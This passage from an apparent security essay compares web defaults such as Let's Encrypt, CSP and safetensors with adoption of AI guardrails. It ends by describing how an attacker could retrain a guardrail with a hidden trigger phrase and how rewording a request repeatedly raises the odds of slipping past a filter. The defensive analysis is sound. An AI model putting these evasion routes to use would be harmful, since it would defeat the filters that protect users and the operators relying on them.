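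Browsers also put pressure on site owners. Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages "Not Secure", but DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that users can overlook these labels, which appear only after the connection has exposed the user's data. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. In an earlier trial, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week.

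Before the change, Chrome's developers contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Thompson and colleagues write that switching "simply has not received attention" at many of these companies, though it wasn't especially hard. Free certificates had been available for a decade by then, so some organizations may still not adopt a free and easy tool until someone presses them to.

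The effects of Let's Encrypt are hard to separate from those of the warnings because both grew over the same years. Hosting companies also turned on HTTPS for their customers, an approach that has worked for other protections too. Most of GoDaddy's customers have probably never heard of a protective setting called Content Security Policy, but HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of the latest Web Almanac (a regular survey of millions of websites), found it on 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder, compared with 21.9% of all sites.

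Companies that host open-weight models could do something similar by running a basic guardrail on every model unless the customer turns it off. This would protect developers who never install one. Red Hat already includes NeMo Guardrails in its platform, but customers still have to write or choose the rules.

AI guardrails differ from Let's Encrypt at that step. Let's Encrypt can use software to check whether each applicant controls the domain, and the test is the same for everyone. A guardrail needs rules that suit the product, so no single default would work for every customer. AI also has no equivalent of the browser's warning. Browsers can check the encryption of every site they visit, but a user's phone can't tell whether a chatbot has a working guardrail. Legal incentives such as those in Texas might supply some of the missing pressure to adopt guardrails, though much less directly.

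### A browser defence that most sites weaken

Content Security Policy (CSP) is free and works in all the main browsers. Its most important use is against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a trusted website deliver harmful code. For instance, someone could hide a script in a comment on a badly written forum, and the browser of everyone who opened the page would run it. With CSP, the site specifies which scripts are allowed, and the browser blocks any others.

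Many sites have their own scripts written directly into their pages, and a strict policy blocks those too. The developer can rewrite the pages or add a setting called "unsafe-inline", which permits every script in the page, normally including the one in the comment. The site works again and still has a CSP, but the policy no longer stops the attack.

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google measured how often this happened. They found 26,011 different Content Security Policies on about 1.7 million hosts in Google's search index. Attackers could bypass 94.72% of the policies, and 99.34% of the hosts got no protection against cross-site scripting. Some developers had tried to limit the risk by allowing scripts only from particular outside domains, but 14 of the 15 most commonly allowed domains also hosted something an attacker could use to run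 code.

CSP has since become more common. HTTP Archive found it on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% in its previous report. But among policies with settings for scripts, 92% include "unsafe-inline" and 77% include "unsafe-eval", which lets a page run text as code.

The 92% slightly exaggerates the problem. About 20% of these policies use nonces, which are random one-time codes that the site attaches to each approved script, and modern browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" when a policy has one. Even if every policy with a nonce also includes "unsafe-inline", that leaves

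92% − 20% = 72%

with "unsafe-inline" and no nonce. A few of those may use hashes, which identify approved scripts by their content and have the same effect.

Report URI (2026), a company that sells CSP monitoring, found a much lower rate of "unsafe-inline", 46.8% of 170,057 policies in June 2026. The samples differ, but the main reason is probably that Report URI counted all policies, including those with no rules for scripts. Many sites use CSP only to upgrade connections to HTTPS or to stop other sites from embedding their pages, which is not a misconfiguration.

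A well-built policy does seem to help. Cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payments to people who reported security flaws in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. Report URI links the fall to Google adopting stricter policies, but it has an interest in that explanation, and the share could also have fallen because Google paid more for other kinds of flaw. Google also has far more security engineers than a typical website owner.

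Guardrails can lose their effect in much the same way. A strict setting blocks something harmless, somebody loosens it to get the product working, and nothing visibly goes wrong afterwards. The default in Guardrails AI has a very similar effect, since it records a failure but lets the text through. Running NeMo Guardrails with no rails resembles a mistake that HTTP Archive found on 5,564 mobile pages, which put X-Frame-Options, another protective setting, where browsers ignore it. HTTP Archive warns that such mistakes give developers "a false sense of security".

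Outsiders can find a misconfigured content security policy (CSP) more easily than a misconfigured guardrail. Anyone can read a website's CSP, which is how researchers checked 1.7 million hosts. A company's guardrail settings are usually on its own servers, so nobody can produce a comparable figure for closed AI products. Fixing the settings also achieves less in a guardrail. A strict CSP blocks every script that isn't on its allowlist, while a correctly configured content filter still misses some harmful messages.

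### Why developers ignore warnings

Static analysis tools check a program's code for likely mistakes without running it. Dependency alerts warn developers that a library they use has a known flaw. Both are widely available for free, but developers leave many of the warnings unresolved.

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). The developers complained about false alarms and about warnings that didn't explain the problem or how to fix it. In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (2017), Kula, German and colleagues studied more than 4,600 GitHub projects and found that 81.5% still had outdated libraries. When they contacted developers whose projects used a vulnerable library, 69% of those who replied said they hadn't known.

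Facebook found that the timing of warnings can greatly affect whether developers act on them. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019), the company first ran its free analysis tool, Infer, overnight and gave developers a list of possible bugs, almost none of which they fixed. Facebook then ran Infer on each code change as a developer submitted it and posted the warnings alongside colleagues' comments. The share fixed rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false positive rate were the same.

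A developer who has just written some code remembers how it works and expects to revise it. To act on the overnight list, developers had to stop their current work and return to old code, and Facebook first had to work out who should fix each bug.

Offering a ready-made fix also helps. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 7,470 projects. Those that received automatic proposals to update a library upgraded 1.6 times as often as those with no such tool, but developers accepted only about a third of the proposals. Developers accept security fixes more often. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) found that they accepted about 65% of the security updates proposed by Dependabot, GitHub's free updating tool, often within a day. Neither study was a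 randomised experiment, and projects that install an updating tool may already care more about updates.

OneShield's bot for InstructLab used the better of Facebook's two approaches by alerting reviewers before the project accepted a submission. An alert in a log is more like Facebook's overnight list, and many guardrails raise so many false alarms that staff have another reason to ignore it.

But Facebook's 70% is a poor guide to what guardrail alerts could achieve. A developer can change and test the line of code that a warning points to, but an alert about a suicidal user concerns another person, whose problem no edit will solve. Delay also does more damage with guardrail alerts. Fixing a bug a month late still prevents later attacks, but reading an alert a month late can't stop an email that an agent has already sent.

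### Safetensors and pickle

Safetensors, a free file format for AI models, belongs to both fields. It solves an ordinary security problem in the way people share models.

Developers have long saved models with pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so opening someone else's pickle file is much like running their program. An attacker could publish a model that works normally but copies the user's passwords as it loads.

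Hugging Face released safetensors, a file format for AI models, in 2022. Each file begins with a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers in the model. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, so the file contains no code. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

Safetensors has become the usual format for new models, but it has not fully replaced pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou et al., 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. The share of users at risk is probably lower, because a model's page can offer both formats and Hugging Face's own software defaults to the safe one.

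Defaults have driven much of the change here too. In late 2023, Hugging Face's main software library began saving models as safetensors unless the user chose otherwise. This did not change the models already online. In January 2025, PyTorch, the software that most developers use to build models, started blocking most of the dangerous instructions in pickle files by default. Users could already turn on this protection in older versions, but researchers found a way to run code in those versions despite it.

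Removing a capability is more reliable than looking for its misuse. Hugging Face also scans uploaded pickle files for dangerous instructions, but in February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. Their creators had deliberately damaged the files so that the harmful code ran before the computer reached the damaged part. This attack can't work in safetensors, because the format has no place for executable code.

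Safetensors makes a model safe to load, but the model may still write insecure code or explain how to make a weapon. Some models also come with separate Python files, which users have to trust just as they did before safetensors.

### Coding agents that leave safeguards unused

A project's code often contains safeguards, such as a function that checks whether a user has permission to see a record. These protect a new feature only if the person or agent writing it uses them. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) reported that coding agents often don't use them.

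The researchers built 145 tasks from real security flaws in 51 open-source projects. In each task, they deleted the flawed code and asked a model to write it again from a description of what it should do. The description didn't mention security. They then ran ordinary tests to see whether the new code worked, and repeated the original attack to see whether it was safe.

The study tested three agents: Claude Code and two versions of the free SWE-agent, each running a different model. Over 1,305 runs, the agents' code passed the ordinary tests 70–74% of the time, but it passed them and also withstood the attack only 16–18% of the time. The agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs, and in 41% of those runs they didn't use it. On average, the agents both found and used the safeguard in only about 18% of runs (31% × 59%).

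| What the agent did | Runs with code that worked and withstood the attack |
|---|---|
| Never saw the safeguard | 12.7% |
| Saw it but didn't use it | 15.8% |
| Saw it and used it | 34.5% |

About 71% of the agents' searches were for something they needed to make the feature work, such as a file format, and 9% were for a security concept.

The last row of the table also shows that using a safeguard often isn't enough. One task came from OpenEMR, a medical records system in which any logged-in user could change a patient's record. The correct permission check was in another file. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave six models the relevant code, and 12 of 18 attempts were secure. In four of the other six, the new code checked the user's permission only after it had processed the request.

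General reminders about security helped little. Adding a security instruction raised the share of secure code by 1.3 percentage points, while supplying the project's safeguards and the code around them raised it by 12.2 points, from 12.6% to 24.8%. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, which examined the versions of outside libraries that ten models chose when given 1,000 programming questions. Among the tasks where a model named a version, 36.7–55.7% included at least one with a known security flaw. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but setting the versions for them greatly reduced the number of flaws.

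This matters for guardrails because they, too, are code that a new feature has to call. An agent asked to add an email feature could write one that works but doesn't call the existing guardrail, even though neither the developers nor the agent decided to leave it out.

Agents resemble busy developers in this respect, but they are easier to correct. A company can require every agent to search for existing safeguards before it edits sensitive code, and reject any change that doesn't call the guardrail. Yu and colleagues suggest similar measures but haven't tested them. Their percentages may make current practice look worse than it is, because the agents used models that newer ones have replaced, and every task involved code where someone had already made a security mistake. The comparison in the table also isn't controlled, because agents may find safeguards more often in tasks that are easier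 to make secure.

### When attackers take over the security tool

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many projects run it automatically whenever their code changes. In March 2026, attackers with stolen credentials published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected most of the version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, so even projects that specified an older version could receive the malicious code. The malicious code stole passwords and access keys from the servers where it ran, then ran the normal scan, which made it harder to notice.

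A few days later, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to models from many different companies. LiteLLM's developers traced the break-in to their use of Trivy, a security scanner they had been running on their code, as good practice recommends.

The same thing could happen with a free AI safety tool. A guardrail may process every message that customers send, and an evaluation harness often stores access keys for several companies' models. Both may download updates automatically. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the tool only the permissions it needs and by using a cryptographic fingerprint to specify the exact code to install, instead of a version label that someone can redirect to different code. But a fixed copy doesn't receive bug fixes or defenses against new attacks, so somebody has to review and approve each update.

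A compromised guardrail model might be harder to detect than a compromised scanner such as Trivy. Security researchers could read the malicious code in Trivy and work out what it did. If an attacker retrained a guardrail to approve any message containing a certain phrase, the change would be spread across billions of model weights. Ordinary tests would miss it unless they happened to include the phrase.

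### Valid certificates and harmful content

Let's Encrypt's history shows the limits of comparing certificates with guardrails. Criminals can get certificates too, and by some measures more than half of phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords, used HTTPS by 2019. The certificates on these sites are valid because a certificate only confirms that the server belongs to the domain, not that the site's owner is honest.

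Let's Encrypt stopped checking applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites. Aas and colleagues explain that judging content would mean false positives and disputes about what counts as safe. They also ask whether a major news site should lose its certificate because one advertisement on one page contained malware. Let's Encrypt could leave this problem to browsers and search engines, but guardrails can't avoid it because their purpose is to judge content.

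That judgment is a matter of degree and depends on context. A nurse, a worried parent and someone planning suicide might all use the same words to ask about the lethal dose of a common painkiller. More computing power or a better-written rule won't help if the conversation doesn't contain the necessary facts. By contrast, a browser can check a site's certificate without any information about why someone is visiting.

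Software patches and filters also fail in different ways. A good patch closes a known flaw, so repeating the old attack a thousand times gets the attacker nowhere. A filter only lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and an attacker rewords the request so that each attempt has an independent 5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is

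1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

In practice, the attempts won't be fully independent, because a filter that blocks one version of a request will often block similar ones. But the attacker can learn from each refusal. Limiting attempts and closing suspicious accounts therefore matter much more for a filter than for a patch.

The contrast has exceptions. Patches are sometimes incomplete, as Weng and colleagues found in AI agents, and many software security tools work by probability, including spam filters and static analysis. When Yu and colleagues ran static analysis on AI-written code, it missed 40% of the programs that their attacks broke into. It also flagged 27% of the programs that withstood the attacks, though some of those may have had other real flaws. Guardrails are more like these tools than like certificates.
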